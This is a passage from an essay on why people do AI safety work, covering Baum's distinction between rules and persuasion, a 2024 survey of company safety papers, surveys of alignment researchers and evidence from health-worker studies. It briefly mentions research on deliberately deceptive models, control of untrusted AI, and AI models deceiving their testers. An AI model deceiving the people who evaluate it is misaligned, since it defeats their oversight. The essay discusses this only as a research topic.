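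### Baum's case for making researchers want safe AI

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, applied this kind of psychology to AI in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017). He distinguishes extrinsic measures, which constrain or reward AI researchers regardless of what they want, from intrinsic measures, which make them want to build safe and beneficial AI. A law requiring safety tests is extrinsic, while persuading researchers that good engineers test their systems, or having respected colleagues explain the dangers, is intrinsic.

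Baum thought that people concerned about AI had paid too much attention to extrinsic measures. He wrote that intrinsic measures are at least as important, a claim sometimes overstated as saying that researchers respond better to persuasion than to rules. He also argued that researchers' attitudes can determine whether a rule works. Researchers who think a required test is pointless may do the minimum or look for a way around it. Those who helped design the test may apply it to dangers the law doesn't cover.

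The evidence partly supports letting altruistic motivation shape safety work. The Haifa fines show that a badly designed penalty can make behaviour worse, and Bellé's nurses show that people can work better after a reminder of whom they are helping. Intrinsic motivation also predicts the quality of work better than incentives do, and safety work depends on quality. But none of these studies involved AI researchers, and they give no reason to do without rules. The results from Sierra Leone suggest that monitoring and money can improve public service without much harm to intrinsic motivation.

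Baum's argument also applies more easily to individual researchers than to companies. A team that wants to spend six months on a safety problem needs funding from an executive, who has to consider customers and competitors. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) examined 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, at 39%, was about learning from human feedback, which also makes chatbots more pleasant to use. None of the papers were about the risks that arise when AI systems interact, or about controlling AI systems that developers do not trust.

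This seems to be evidence that commercial motives decide what gets studied, though the companies may not publish all their research, and the second-largest group of papers (24%) was about understanding what happens inside AI models, which has less obvious commercial uses. Only one of the 80 papers was about building deliberately deceptive models to study them, and Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies to have much more reason to do such work in future. Anthropic has nevertheless published more of it since. Its researchers may be following their own concerns, or a reputation for safety may have become more valuable.

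The three researchers note that the values of leaders and staff may lead the companies to do more safety work than their commercial interests would lead them to do. But the researchers left values out of the analysis because they could not tell how values would affect the choice of research topics.

This evidence suggests that rules and persuasion should support each other. A regulator could require companies to test for certain dangers, set penalties large enough to matter to them, and ask working researchers to help write the tests. The researchers would then have less reason to see the law as a formality imposed by others, and the companies would still have to obey it if their enthusiasm faded.

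### What surveys say about AI safety researchers

Little is known about why people work on AI safety. In 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does safety research, surveyed more than 100 researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and gave a similar survey to about 250 effective altruists. Most of the alignment researchers did not think their field was on course to solve the problem. The surveys also covered personality and moral outlook, but a person's moral outlook does not show why she took her job, since even a committed utilitarian may have joined a laboratory for the salary.

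Surveys of effective altruists are larger but less relevant, because most AI safety researchers probably do not belong to the movement. Nolan and Forlini cite one from 2024 in which 70% of respondents leaned left, about 69% were men, and the average age was 32.

Both kinds of survey also depend on volunteers. Suppose that half of all AI safety researchers are mainly altruistic, and that 30% of them answer a survey about values, compared with 10% of everyone else. Three quarters of the responses would come from altruists. The Danish researchers could check for this problem because the university gave them a list of every student. Nobody has a complete list of AI safety researchers, and people disagree about who should be on it.

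Respondents may also be unable or unwilling to name their real motives. Someone whose friends all talk about saving humanity may be embarrassed to admit, even in an anonymous survey, that she works for money.

Curiosity probably matters more than any of these surveys show. In their *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Everitt, Lea and Hutter gave two reasons to study the safety of machines that equal or exceed human intelligence. One was that such machines could cause a catastrophe. The other was that they are scientifically interesting, both in theory and for the philosophical question of how people could control something cleverer than themselves. A researcher moved only by the second reason is not altruistically motivated, even if her work is good.

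No published study appears to link the motives of AI safety researchers to the quality or honesty of their work, so it is unknown whether the altruists among them find more faults than their colleagues, report awkward results more often, or make more mistakes. Claims that altruism improves or distorts safety research are based on arguments and on evidence from other jobs.

### From clinics to AI laboratories

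Ashraf and colleagues would expect their Zambian result to hold elsewhere under three conditions: people must know that the job helps society, recruiters must be able to recognise ability, and the job must reward ability less than other jobs do. These conditions give a rough way to judge what carries over.

Leading AI companies do not meet the last condition, which the researchers consider the most important, because they pay able people extremely well. In the model, a laboratory that paid the full market rate for ability would add *a*² + *a* to the value of the job. These terms would cancel out on both sides of the inequality, so everyone would want to work there, however much or little they cared about others. Choosing the most able applicants would then no longer automatically bring in altruists. The Danish results are consistent with this, because the students who cared most about pay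 cheated more and preferred the sector that paid better.

Government institutes and charities that work on AI safety are closer to the Zambian clinics. A talented engineer who joins one usually gives up a lot of money, so she probably has another strong reason to join, which may be altruism, influence over policy or the freedom to publish. The Zambian evidence suggests that these employers could offer better pay and careers without losing altruistic people, as long as they still paid less than the companies and chose carefully among many applicants.

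The condition about helping society is also harder to meet in AI safety. Everyone in a Zambian village could see that a health worker was useful. People who worry about AI disagree about whether safety work at a leading company protects the public or mainly helps the company build more powerful systems sooner. An altruist who takes the second view will stay away from such a job, just as Uganda's health volunteers stayed away from what looked like a sales job, and higher pay will not change her mind.

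Some abilities are easier to recognise than others. A laboratory can test whether an applicant writes good code, but it has few ways to test whether she would notice an AI model deceiving her, because nobody has a long record of successes and failures to compare her with.

The results of AI safety work are much harder to check than those of health work. Zambian health workers sent a text message after each visit, and researchers then asked households whether the visits had taken place and weighed the children. Concern for others could matter more in safety testing, where much of the work goes unobserved, but experiments in which researchers could count visits cannot show how much more.

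The dice games are more relevant because they measure whether people lie when nobody can catch them. The Danish evidence shows that altruists lied less for their own gain, but not whether they would also lie less for a cause. A safety researcher who exaggerates a danger may be trying to protect the public, unlike a student who lies to pocket 33 cents. In other experiments, people cheated more when a charity also benefited.

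Organisations that train new safety researchers could find out more at little cost. A fellowship with hundreds of applicants could show half of its potential applicants an advertisement about protecting humanity and the other half one about starting a career in a growing field. Selectors would not know which advertisement each applicant had seen. The fellows would then all look for faults planted in the same AI models. If one group found more faults, or admitted more often that a test had been inconclusive, the organisers would have the first direct evidence on whom to recruit. They could also study lying for a cause by adding a task in which an exaggerated report would seem to help the public, and seeing who exaggerated.
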